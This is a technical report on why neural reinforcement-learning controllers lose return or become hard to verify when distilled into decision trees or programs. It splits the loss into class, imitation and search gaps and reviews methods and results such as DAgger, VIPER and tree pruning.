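# Why neural controllers resist distillation into trees and programs: the student language, the teacher or the task

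## Copying a neural controller into a tree or program

A controller is a rule that determines a system's next action from its current state, such as the joint angles of a robot. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a neural network as a controller by trial and error. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that its actions earn more reward, which is a numerical score of their results. These controllers play video games and steer simulated robots well, but nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do in a state that testing missed. One remedy is to copy the network into a decision tree or a short program, which is called distillation, and then prove safety properties of the copy.

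Distillation works on small control problems, but on harder ones the copy often earns far less reward than the network or grows too large to verify formally. The cause might lie in the language of trees and programs, the network's solution, the learning procedure or the task itself.

### A cart, a pole and a policy

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states a system can be in, the actions the controller can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

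The usual first example is the cart-pole. A pole is hinged on a cart, and the controller must keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state is four numbers, the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard settings. All four numbers start between −0.05 and 0.05, and the episode fails once the cart is more than 2.4 units from the center or the pole leans more than 0.2094 radians, about 12 degrees. Each step before failure earns a reward of 1, and the episode stops after 500 steps.

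A policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Its return, J, is the total reward it collects in an episode, which researchers estimate by averaging over many episodes. J* is the best achievable return, here 500, and a policy is near-optimal if its return is within a stated tolerance of J*.

A decision tree expresses a policy as nested tests, where each internal node compares one observed number with a cutoff and each leaf names an action. Very small trees can be enough. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found a tree with a single test that collects the maximum return of 200 in a cart-pole variant where the cart must also travel to the right. A programmatic policy is more general. It is written as readable code and may contain formulas or a state machine as well as tests.

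Trees suit verification because their tests cut the state space into boxes, and inside each box the action is constant. A verifier can split the box of start states along the tree's thresholds, use the known physics to compute where each piece goes in one step, and repeat, checking after each step whether any piece has crossed the failure limits. If none has, the proof covers every start state, including those that no test run sampled. The boundaries between a network's actions do not line up with the axes in this way. Bastani and colleagues compared verification times on the video game Pong by computing how far a state can shift before the chosen action changes. Their 769-node tree needed just under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a verifier for networks, needed 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of its one-hour limit on the fifth. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025),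 in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that such times are not strictly comparable because trees and networks need different verification software. That is fair, but the software differences would have to be very large to explain ratios above 200.

### Fitting the copy

The teacher is the original network, and the student is the tree or program fitted to it. The simplest procedure, behavior cloning, runs the teacher, records the teacher's action in each state it visits, and fits a tree to these state-action pairs. Most researchers fit the tree with the CART algorithm, which grows it by repeatedly choosing the threshold that best separates the recorded actions.

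Cloning trains the student only on states that the teacher reaches, a known weakness that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out to repair in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One wrong action can carry the student into a state the data never covered, where it is likely to err again. If the student errs at a rate e on the teacher's states, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the student can lose up to T²e over T steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 40 steps' worth of reward, although the student would make only 0.2 mistakes on average if it stayed among the teacher's states. Ross and colleagues saw the effect in Super Mario Bros. Their teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right against one and got stuck there.

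Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the student goes:

1. Run the teacher, and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a student to these pairs.
3. Run the student, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the teacher for its action in each of those states, and add the new pairs to the old ones.
5. Fit a new student to all the data, and go back to step 3.

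After a fixed number of rounds, DAgger returns the student that does best in validation. In a kart-racing game with a human teacher, more laps of data did not improve the clone, but after 15 rounds DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. Kohler and colleagues confirmed the advantage on a larger scale in 2025, fitting roughly 40,000 students, including linear rules, trees and very small networks. DAgger beat cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

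CART fits only trees, so a student program needs a different fitting method. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, first train a network to drive a simulated racing car. They then search neighboring programs in a small programming language for one that behaves more like the network.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher alike. In cart-pole that is plainly wrong: with the pole upright and the cart centered, either push is harmless, while near 12 degrees one wrong push ends the episode. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adds this information. Let V(s) be the return the teacher goes on to collect from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the return if it takes action a first and follows its own policy afterwards. VIPER gives each state the weight

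w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all actions a. The weight is the cost of the worst available action. VIPER follows DAgger's loop, but before each fit it resamples the data in proportion to w(s), so CART spends its limited number of splits where mistakes are expensive.

Bastani and colleagues use a row of states to show the problem with counting disagreements between student and teacher. The controller starts in the middle. Stepping down near the left end gives a reward of T, and walking to the right end gives slightly less. The teacher walks left and steps down. Suppose the student can only be one of two policies, "always left" or "always right". "Always left" agrees with the teacher everywhere on the route except where it should step down, and it earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly T. Counting disagreements therefore selects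 "always left", whereas adding up the reward lost through the student's own actions selects "always right".

VIPER's weight is cruder than that cost because it uses the worst action instead of the one the student takes. In the row of states, stepping down in the wrong place forfeits everything, so every state before the right end has the same weight and VIPER's resampling would still favor "always left". This problem disappears when there are only two actions, as in cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues prove that the student's loss grows only linearly with T if the weighted training error is small, but the proof needs a convex loss function, which trees do not have, so VIPER is a heuristic for them.

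Studies disagree on how much the weighting helps in practice. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 with plain DAgger. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the original Atari version and found no difference on average. They suggest several possible reasons: their teacher may have estimated Q poorly, their trees could test the difference between two observed numbers, and they capped the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues capped the depth.

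### Three meanings of failure

When a paper reports that distillation failed, the student may have low fidelity, earn low return, or be too large to verify. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

Fidelity is the share of states, held out from the fitting, in which the student picks the teacher's action. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the controllers of simulated drone teams into trees. The trees reached 78.2% fidelity with the raw observations, 14 numbers per drone, and 97.9% with hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target.

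High fidelity gives a weaker guarantee of return than it seems to. A theorem in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) shows that the student loses at most 2Rd/(1 − γ)² of discounted return. Here d is the share of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them, in which student and teacher disagree, R is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With a disagreement rate of 2.1%, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 420. No policy can collect more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss below 10, the student would have to disagree with the teacher in fewer than one state in 2,000. Real losses can be far smaller than the bound. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone study, the safety figures computed from the trees were within 0.6 percentage points of those from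 simulations of the original networks.

Some papers compare a student's return with its teacher's, and others compare it with a fixed score that counts as solving the task. Neither benchmark is J*, since a teacher may be poor. In a 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, students almost always matched their teachers on classic control tasks. On simulated robots and Atari games, students did worse than their teachers on average, even with the best copying method for each group. No student reached the solving score on the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

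A student can also copy its teacher well and still be too large to verify. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, and they don't report verifying it. Size matters because every threshold can split the set of reachable states into more pieces, and the pieces multiply with each step. König and colleagues ran into this on cart-pole, which has four state variables, using trees of at most 128 leaves that they had trained without a teacher. In 40 of 48 runs, their verifier ran out of memory before covering 200 steps.

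However, a tree that fails verification may actually be unsafe. König and colleagues also used VIPER to extract 21 cart-pole trees with between 2 and 128 leaves, and none passed verification for 200 steps. For 20 of them, they found actual episodes that broke the limits. One of these trees had a near-maximal average return and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states, so an ordinary evaluation over 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the failures. The earlier cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues covered only the first ten steps.

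### The 2026 pruning study

Even with the same size limit, how much of its teacher's return a student keeps varies widely from task to task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used the 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues to copy each of ten ready-made neural teachers into a tree with at most 1,024 leaves (2,047 nodes). The table gives the average returns and the spreads they report. Higher returns are better on every task, including when they are negative.

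| Task | Teacher's return | Student's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
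| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The students match their teachers on MountainCar, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, and on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. But they lose 44% of the teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The spread of the Walker2d student's returns is more than half their average, which suggests that it walks well in some episodes and falls early in others.

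Whether the Walker2d student failed depends on what score counts as solving the task. It passes Ringer and Tokic's own threshold of 1,500 but misses the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues used in 2025. The HalfCheetah student earned more than the network that Bastani and colleagues copied in 2018, although the versions of the simulated task may differ. It scored so far below its teacher partly because the teacher was so strong.

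The LunarLander student beat its teacher by 84 points. A student that took the teacher's action in every state would earn the teacher's return, so the gain must come from states where the two act differently. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler copy generalized better. Alternatively, the teacher, which was trained to output action probabilities, may do worse when it samples from them than when it always takes the most likely action. The theorem paper *From Black Box to Executable Logic* notes that either approach can do better.

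Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees in three ways. One method cuts everything below a chosen depth, and another turns a node into a leaf once the recorded actions there are nearly uniform. Their own method runs the policy, counts the visits to each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and measures the return again. If the return has dropped too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. It has to keep measuring the return because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, which is also the reason for VIPER's weights. Their method did best on most tasks.

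On most tasks the return declined gradually as the trees shrank, then dropped sharply below some size. The CartPole tree had grown far larger than necessary and could be pruned to six leaves without loss. The MountainCar trees never used more than 340 leaves, even with a cap of 2,048. The size of a fitted tree can therefore depend more on the cap than on the task.

On LunarLanderContinuous, return changed less regularly with tree size. The 1,024-leaf tree's return was 236.5, about 90% of the teacher's. Return fell to 136.8 at 121 leaves but was 206.4 at 32 leaves, with a spread of 91. Spreads this wide make the change between any two consecutive sizes unreliable, but the 32-leaf tree kept most of the 1,024-leaf tree's return.

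Ringer and Tokic think the loss on HalfCheetah and Walker2d likely occurred because 1,024 leaves were too few. They could not test this by pruning, which only removes leaves, and they lacked the computing power to distill larger trees.

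## Four explanations of a failed copy

If Ringer and Tokic are right about their leaf limit, the trouble on HalfCheetah and Walker2d lies in the student class, which is the set of all policies the student could be, given its language and size limit. But the same loss of return could arise in other ways. There are four explanations to consider:

- The student class contains no good policy.
- The class contains a good policy, but copying this particular teacher leads away from it.
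- The class contains a good policy that copying would lead to, but the learning procedure does not find it.
- No reasonable language has a short program for any good policy.

"Good" here means near-optimal. Only the last explanation attributes the limit to the task itself. If it is false, some language has a small, good policy, and an engineer might find it by changing the language, the teacher or the learning procedure. The word "reasonable" excludes tricks such as a language with a built-in command that runs the network. Description length makes the idea precise. It is the size in bits of a policy's shortest program in a stated language.

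### Splitting the loss into three gaps

Let Π_k be the student class with size limit k, for example all trees with at most k leaves. Besides the student itself, two of its members matter. The best policy in the class, π_best, has the highest return of any policy in Π_k. The exact best imitator, π_im, agrees with the teacher at least as closely as any other policy in Π_k, by whatever measure of agreement the copying method uses. A perfect fitting algorithm with unlimited data would output π_im. Comparing returns gives three gaps:

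- class gap = J* − J(π_best)
- imitation gap = J(π_best) − J(π_im)
- search gap = J(π_im) − J(student)

The class, imitation and search gaps add up to the whole loss, J* − J(student), because J(π_best) and J(π_im) cancel. The class gap depends only on the task, the language and k. The imitation gap also depends on the teacher and the measure of agreement, and the search gap also depends on the fitting algorithm and its data.

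The class gap cannot be negative, because no policy has a higher return than J*. The imitation gap cannot be negative either, because π_im is in Π_k and π_best has the highest return in Π_k. The search gap can be negative, because a learner that misses the best imitator may find a policy with a higher return. The student's return can exceed π_im's by at most the imitation gap, because the student is also in Π_k.

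A loss measured from the teacher's return instead of J* can also be negative, as it was for Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander student, whose teacher must have been at least about 84 points short of J*. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) gives plausible reasons why students can outdo a teacher: the teacher's training had only partly converged, and the students' training data left out the calm states, so they used their capacity on decisions that mattered. A poor teacher also affects the split. If the best policy in the class earns 10 and the student perfectly copies a teacher that earns 5, the imitation gap is 5.

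Earlier work splits learning error in similar ways. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added optimization error to the usual trade-off between the limits of a model class and the limits of the data. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, divide a learner's shortfall from the expert's return into optimization error, finite-sample error and misspecification error. The first two belong to this report's search gap. Misspecification error arises when the learner's class does not contain the expert's policy. In one of their guarantees, it appears as the distance between the expert's pattern of states and actions and the nearest pattern that any student can produce. That distance can be large even if some student earns nearly as much as the expert in a different way, so this measure does not separate the class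 gap from the imitation gap.

Whether a copy counts as failed also depends on the measure of agreement. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines the best imitator as the policy with the lowest probability of deviating from the expert at any time in an episode, measured in the worse of the training and test environments. This measure is strict because an episode with one deviation counts the same as an episode with fifty.

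Two established terms are easy to confuse with these gaps. According to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025), "representation gap" is the usual name for a student's inability to represent the teacher's policy. Such a gap need not reduce return much. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's and student's policies when the teacher has information that the student lacks.

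One of their examples fits the split well. In its four-door version, the first door pays 1 but needs a code, which the student can learn by trial and error. One of the other three doors pays 2 and the other two pay −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher earns 2, and the best student enters the code and earns 1. An imitator sees the teacher open each of the three doors equally often, so it picks one of them at random and earns −2/3 on average. The class gap is 1, caused by a limit on what the student observes, and the imitation gap is 5/3.

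### Two routes to a goal

The same can happen when student and teacher have identical observations, as an invented example shows. A controller drives a car to a goal. It observes only the distance driven and can steer left or right. A short, narrow route has eight turns that alternate left and right, starting with a left at a fork. Any mistake after the fork sends the car off a cliff, for a return of 0, and reaching the goal gives a return of 10. A right at the fork leads to a long, wide route, where either action is safe and reaching the goal gives a return of 9.

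A tree needs eight leaves for the narrow route, because each leaf covers one unbroken range of distances and the correct action changes at every turn. The wide route needs only one leaf, which always outputs "right". If the teacher takes the narrow route and the student may have at most four leaves, the best policy available to the student takes the wide route and earns 9.

A four-leaf tree can match at most six of the teacher's eight actions. One such tree makes the first three turns correctly and steers right from then on, which takes it off the cliff at the fifth turn. "Always right" matches only four of the teacher's actions. Every four-leaf tree that matches six goes left at the fork, so every best imitator earns 0. If the fitting algorithm finds one of them, the loss of 10 splits into a class gap of 1, an imitation gap of 9 and a search gap of 0.

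VIPER's weights do not help, because they give the fork, the only decision that matters for a four-leaf student, a tenth of the weight of any other turn. At the fork, the teacher would earn 10 by going left and 9 by going right, so the weight is 1. At every later turn, a mistake lowers the return by 10, so the weight is 10. With one recorded state per turn, the best four-leaf imitator under these weights still goes left. The return also does not improve gradually with more leaves. A six-leaf tree can match seven of the eight actions and still earn 0, whereas an eight-leaf tree copies the teacher perfectly and earns 10.

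The example is a numerical version of a problem that *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes as a weakness of its own algorithm, AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe extends DAgger by learning from the cost of actions. It runs the learner up to a random time, tries an action, hands control to the expert and records the cost of the rest of the episode. Because the expert drives from then on, the short road has a low recorded cost even if no policy in the class can stay on it. The paper's guarantee limits the extra cost to T times the smallest error that the class can achieve on the recorded costs, and here that error is large.

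If the wide route is closed, so that turning right at the fork also earns 0, no four-leaf tree can reach the goal, and the best return in the class falls from 9 to 0. The loss of 10 is then entirely class gap, with no imitation gap or search gap. The teacher, the training data and the student are unchanged, and the student still matches six of eight actions and earns 0. An ordinary distillation report, which gives fidelity, size and return, would therefore be the same for both tasks.

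### Tests that separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change something and measure the return again, or prove something about the whole class. There are five main tests:

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize return directly in the same class, with no teacher | A better policy exists in the class. The improvement is a minimum for the imitation and search gaps together. | Undecided: the class may hold no better policy, or the direct search may have missed it. |
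| Enlarge the class and copy again | The old limit mattered, through any of the three gaps. | Undecided: the new limit may still be too small, or the teacher or the fitting may be at fault. |
| Change the teacher and keep the class | The class contains a better policy than the old copy, so the class gap was not the whole loss. | Undecided: another teacher might still work. |
| Solve exactly for the best policy in the class | This gives the class gap, if J* is known. The rest of the loss is imitation and search. | The solver runs out of time, and its bounds limit the class gap only to a range. |
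| Prove a lower bound on the size of every near-optimal policy | The class gap exceeds the tolerance at every smaller size. The limit is intrinsic only if the bound holds in every reasonable language. | Undecided: a small policy may exist without anyone having found it. |

The most natural test of a student class is to optimize it directly, as *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) does with trees. However, a failure is weak evidence against the class, because the search itself may have failed. One way to search for programs is to train a smooth mixture of many programs and then extract the most likely one. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that the extraction can reduce the return. In extreme cases the mixture collapses into a trivial program, and further tuning may not fix this.

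Local search, which repeatedly alters a program and keeps improvements, has a different weakness, which is that many altered programs behave identically to the original, so the search keeps evaluating the same behavior (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025). In *InnateCoder*, they had a language model write programs, broke these into pieces, kept only pieces that behaved differently from one another, and used them as replacement parts. The search then needed less experience to find good policies in the same language, so a failed search with the older method would have been weak evidence against the language.

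Enlarging the class is simple but leaves more to verify. When Farooq and Iqbal let their drone trees grow from depth 15 to depth 20, the number of internal nodes per drone rose from about 1,800 to 4,200. The resulting improvement can also overstate how much the smaller class limited the student. In the two-route example, going from four leaves to eight raises the return from 0 to 10, although the class gap at four leaves was only 1.

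Comparing policy classes that use different languages means little unless the observations and the reward stay the same. Rajabpour and colleagues reexamined claims that neural networks generalize worse than programs. On a racing simulator, the original networks had crashed on every unfamiliar track. When Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed, most of the networks that learned their training track also finished the unfamiliar ones. In four of five grid-world tasks, networks with fewer inputs earned full scores on much larger grids, where networks that observed the whole grid had scored at most 0.01. The apparent limit of the policy class came at least partly from the inputs and the reward.

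The comparison also depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues (2025) found that small networks tended to be the best students on classic control and trees on Atari games. A failure in one language is therefore poor evidence about others. All of these students were copies of teachers, though, so the ranking may reflect differences in imitation and search as well as in the languages themselves.

Changing the teacher can reveal an imitation gap even if the old teacher was optimal. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between fitting a given policy into a small tree and finding the best policy that any small tree can express. In some of its tasks, a tree of depth 2 was optimal, but the optimal policy that a standard solver computed did not fit even in a tree of depth 5. The solver had picked a complicated policy from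 several equally good ones. In the two-route example, a teacher that takes the wide route earns 1 less than the original teacher, but its four-leaf copy earns 9 more than the original teacher's four-leaf copy.

Some training methods shape the teacher so that it is easier to copy. PROPEL keeps the neural teacher close to what programs can express. *RAIL* (2026) is for teachers that have extra information, and trains them only on information that the student can recover from its own observations.

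### What exact solutions show

Exact solving is the most informative of the tests, but only for small tasks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) writes the task and the tree as one optimization problem. Its variables include each threshold in the tree, each leaf's action and how often the controller takes each action in each state. A solver maximizes the return, and if it finishes, it proves that no tree of that depth has a higher return.

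Vos and Verwer compared these trees with VIPER's on 13 tasks, using an optimal teacher and trees of depth 3. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. On a 4-by-4 frozen lake, where the controller must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, the best tree scored 0.96 and VIPER's scored 0.67. The class gap is therefore 0.04, and the other 0.29 comes from imitation and search. Vos and Verwer attribute the loss to imitation, because a small tree wastes leaves on states that only the teacher reaches. That is plausible, but VIPER also fits its trees greedily, one threshold at a time, so these scores alone do not show how much of the 0.29 comes from imitation and how much from search.

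In another of their tasks, the search gap accounts for almost all of the shortfall. The states are points in a plane, and the correct action follows an XOR pattern, in which diagonally opposite regions need the same action. The reward is 1 for a correct action and −1 for a mistake. The best tree of depth 3 scored 1.00, so it must take the teacher's action almost everywhere. The teacher's policy is therefore in the class, or very nearly, and an exact imitator would also score about 1.00. But VIPER's tree scored 0.34. The class and imitation gaps are close to zero, and the search gap is about 0.66. XOR patterns are hard for greedy algorithms because no single threshold separates the two actions well, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing the first one. Vos and Verwer describe the shortfall in general as an inherent problem of imitation, but here a better tree-fitting algorithm should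 remove it.

These results required a complete model of each task, the largest with 2,424 states. Within two hours, the solver proved its tree optimal in only 7 of the 13 tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues find good trees for much larger tasks, but they also prove that the underlying problem is NP-hard, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. Researchers can't yet calculate the class gap this way for HalfCheetah, which has a continuous state space and no known J*.

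If an exact solver finishes, its result also gives a lower bound on tree size. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a small slippery maze. The only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Depth 2 is therefore enough if the task can tolerate an extra half step on average.

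### Representational and intrinsic limits

A distillation can fail because trees or programs are the wrong language (a representational limit), because the task has no simple solution (an intrinsic limit), because the student cannot follow the teacher, or because the fitting algorithm fails to find a good student. When both routes are open, a one-leaf tree earns 9 out of 10, so neither the language nor the task is much of an obstacle. Most of the loss comes from copying a teacher that the student cannot follow. On the XOR task, the failure comes from the fitting algorithm.

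In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) attribute the performance gap between programs and the networks they imitate to how greatly the two policy spaces differ. To close the gap, they train programs on reward without a teacher. This could help only if the programming language contained better programs than imitation had found, so the difference in policy spaces cannot be the whole explanation.

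An intrinsic limit implies a representational one, because if no reasonable language has a short good policy, then trees don't have one either. The reverse is false. In the task with only the narrow route, trees need eight leaves, and they would need 1,000 if the road had 1,000 turns. But if the turns are evenly spaced, a one-line program can divide the distance by the spacing, round down, and steer left if the result is even. Apart from the few digits that describe the spacing, this program stays the same length however long the road is.

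Suppose instead that 1,000 coin tosses determine the turns. Almost no such sequence can be described much more briefly than by listing the tosses, so if only the narrow route is open, the limit is intrinsic to the task. If the wide route is also open, "always right" still earns 9. The optimal policy is as complex as before, but the task has a very simple solution for anyone who accepts a loss of 1.

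## Student languages that cannot state a good policy briefly

A student class can lack a good policy because its language cannot express one briefly. Languages differ in what a single step can compute, so a decision that takes one step in one language can take hundreds in another.

### What one step can compute

| Language | One step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | Compare one observed number with a cutoff | speed ≤ 0.3 |
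| Oblique tree | Compare a weighted sum of observed numbers with a cutoff | position + 0.5 × speed ≤ 0 |
| Tree with algebraic tests | Compare any formula with a cutoff | position + speed²/2 ≤ 0 |
| Controller formula with history | Compute the action from present and past readings | throttle = 4 × error + 0.01 × sum of past errors |
| Program with memory and loops | Store a value, or repeat an action until a condition holds | reverse until the gap behind is 0.3 m |

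An oblique tree needs only one test to separate two actions along a sloping line, while an axis-aligned tree needs many tests to approximate the line in steps. An oblique tree can also reproduce every decision of a network built from ReLU units, the most common kind, but the tree may be enormous.

These trees output a fixed action at each leaf, whereas a controller formula computes the action. The classic formula is the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which adds up the current error (the target minus the reading), the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the reading, each multiplied by a constant. The sum of errors corrects steady disturbances. If a headwind holds a car below its target speed, the errors accumulate until the extra throttle cancels the wind. A tree that observes only the current speed has no record of past errors, so at a given speed it sets the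 same throttle with or without wind.

The racing programs of Verma and colleagues switch between PID controllers. One that Rajabpour and colleagues print sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the track's center line, and 0.40 otherwise. The whole policy is one if-statement and two formulas. Its output varies smoothly with the engine speed, so a tree would need a separate leaf for every level of acceleration.

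Programs with loops can be shorter still. For instance, if the right action depends on the kth binary digit of an observed number, a tree needs about 2^k leaves, while a program needs a line or two.

### Stopping a cart in the least time

The double integrator, a standard example in control theory, shows how much the choice of test matters. A cart moves along a frictionless track, and the controller sets its acceleration u, which must lie between −1 and 1. The aim is to bring the cart to rest at the origin in the least time. The fastest way is to accelerate fully toward the origin and then brake fully, so the controller only has to decide when to switch. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2. A cart that is left of the origin and moving right should therefore start braking when its remaining distance, −x, equals v²/2. The rule on the other side is the mirror image, and writing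 v|v| instead of v² covers both:

u = −sign(x + v|v|/2).

On the switching curve, where the sum is zero, the cart brakes. From rest at x = −4, it accelerates for 2 seconds, reaches x = −2 at speed 2, and brakes for 2 seconds.

A tree that tests x and v separately cannot follow the curve. The one-test tree "push right if x ≤ −2, otherwise push left" is perfect for the start at −4, but from rest at −1 it pushes the cart away from the origin. Adding tests turns the boundary into a staircase around the curve. For v between −1 and 1, a tree with 2n leaves can keep the staircase within 1/(2n) of the curve, and an oblique tree of the same size can stay within 1/(2n²). With 100 leaves, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.0002.

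The tree needs more leaves as the tolerance tightens. A coarse staircase is enough if a slightly slower trip is acceptable, but getting close to the least time takes a large tree, even though the law itself fits on one line.

How briefly a tree can state a policy depends on its inputs as much as on its tests. If the tree received v|v| as a third input, one oblique test would represent the law exactly. Hand-designed features raised the fidelity of Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees in the same way, by moving part of the computation out of the tree.

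However, a shorter policy is not always easier to verify. A test on x + v|v|/2 produces curved regions instead of boxes, so a verifier has to reason about products of variables, which is harder than comparing numbers with cutoffs.

### One controller, several trees

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, measured the effect of richer tests without a neural teacher. Their tool takes a controller computed by another program and stored as a table of the safe actions in each state. It builds a tree that reproduces the table exactly, so the choice of tests affects only the tree's size.

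Their main example is a cruise control that must never hit the car in front but should stay close to it. The controller's table has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 MB. Standard tree-building methods produced a tree with 987 nodes. A tree needed only 11 nodes when it used algebraic tests that the researchers derived by hand from the equations of motion. As with the cart, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and a single algebraic test can express this. The comparison is not quite exact, because the tree-building method is a heuristic and a smaller ordinary tree may exist.

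Counting nodes also understates the size of policies in richer languages, since one node can contain a long formula. Kohler and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by translating every student into plain Python and measuring its size in bytes. By this measure, small networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor of the size of good policies.

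However, a large tree is not always due to the limits of its language. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) used the first version of *dtControl* on a heating controller for ten rooms, with heaters in two of them, that has 52,488 allowed state-action pairs. An axis-aligned tree that kept every allowed action had 8,648 decision nodes. Fixing one action per state in advance cut the number to 2,703. They then let the tree-building algorithm choose among the allowed actions as it went, favoring whichever action was most common in the states it was trying to group. The resulting tree had 3 decision nodes, used the same kind of test and was still provably safe.

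The same freedom can ruin a controller that has to do more than stay safe. The cruise control also shrinks to 3 nodes if the algorithm may pick any safe action, but then the car only slows to its minimum speed, which avoids hitting the car in front but doesn't keep it close.

### Slanted tests on Atari games and robots

For students copied from networks, the clearest evidence that language matters comes from INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, because they kept the teachers fixed and changed the tests the students could use. They trained a network on each of eight Atari games and gave the students the coordinates of the objects on screen. They also added the difference between every pair of coordinates to each state, so that CART could split on these differences. A single split could then compare the heights of the paddle and the ball, or measure a player's speed by comparing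 its position with that in the previous frame.

With 64 nodes, trees that had these difference tests matched or beat their teachers on six of the eight games. Without the tests, no tree came close to its teacher, even with many nodes. This is good evidence that axis-aligned trees of these sizes have a large class gap on Atari games. It is not proof, because CART chooses its tests greedily and nobody searched the class directly for trees with high return.

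The larger language also made fitting harder. A state with 200 coordinates has 19,900 pairs, and on three games the fitting ran out of memory. Kohler and colleagues solved this by removing coordinates that never change, which cut the inputs for Seaquest from 172 to 54. A richer language can therefore shrink the class gap while widening the search gap.

A failure in a richer language is also hard to interpret, as Tennis shows. No 64-node tree matched the teacher there. Kohler and colleagues then fitted two 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, and joined them with a single test of which player is higher on the screen. The combination beat both the 32-node and the 64-node trees, yet it is also an oblique tree, with about 65 nodes. Much of the 64-node tree's shortfall must therefore have come from how the researchers fitted it.

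On simulated robots, INTERPRETER's trees matched their teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper. The HalfCheetah result is surprising because Ringer and Tokic, who adapted the same method, lost 44% of their teacher's return there with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. They describe fitting an ordinary tree classifier and do not mention difference tests. If they left those tests out, their student language could explain the loss better than the leaf limit they suspected. The two studies used different versions of the simulated robot, so the comparison is only suggestive.

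Full formulas can be far shorter than trees. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) copied a small network, with about 720 weights, that swings a pendulum upright and balances it. After four rounds of imitation, the search found this policy, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity:

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(ω − 1 + exp(cos θ)²))).

The sign function returns only 1 or −1 (or 0 at the boundary), so the cosine is either −0.91 or 0.93 and the policy has two branches. If ω + exp(2 cos θ) is greater than 1, it applies a torque of −0.91 sin θ, which near the top pushes the pendulum back toward upright. Otherwise it applies 0.93 sin θ. By round 56 the search had reached a program of 121 tokens. Most of the added length went into matching the teacher network more closely, and the program's reward was only slightly higher.

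### Memory for repeated maneuvers

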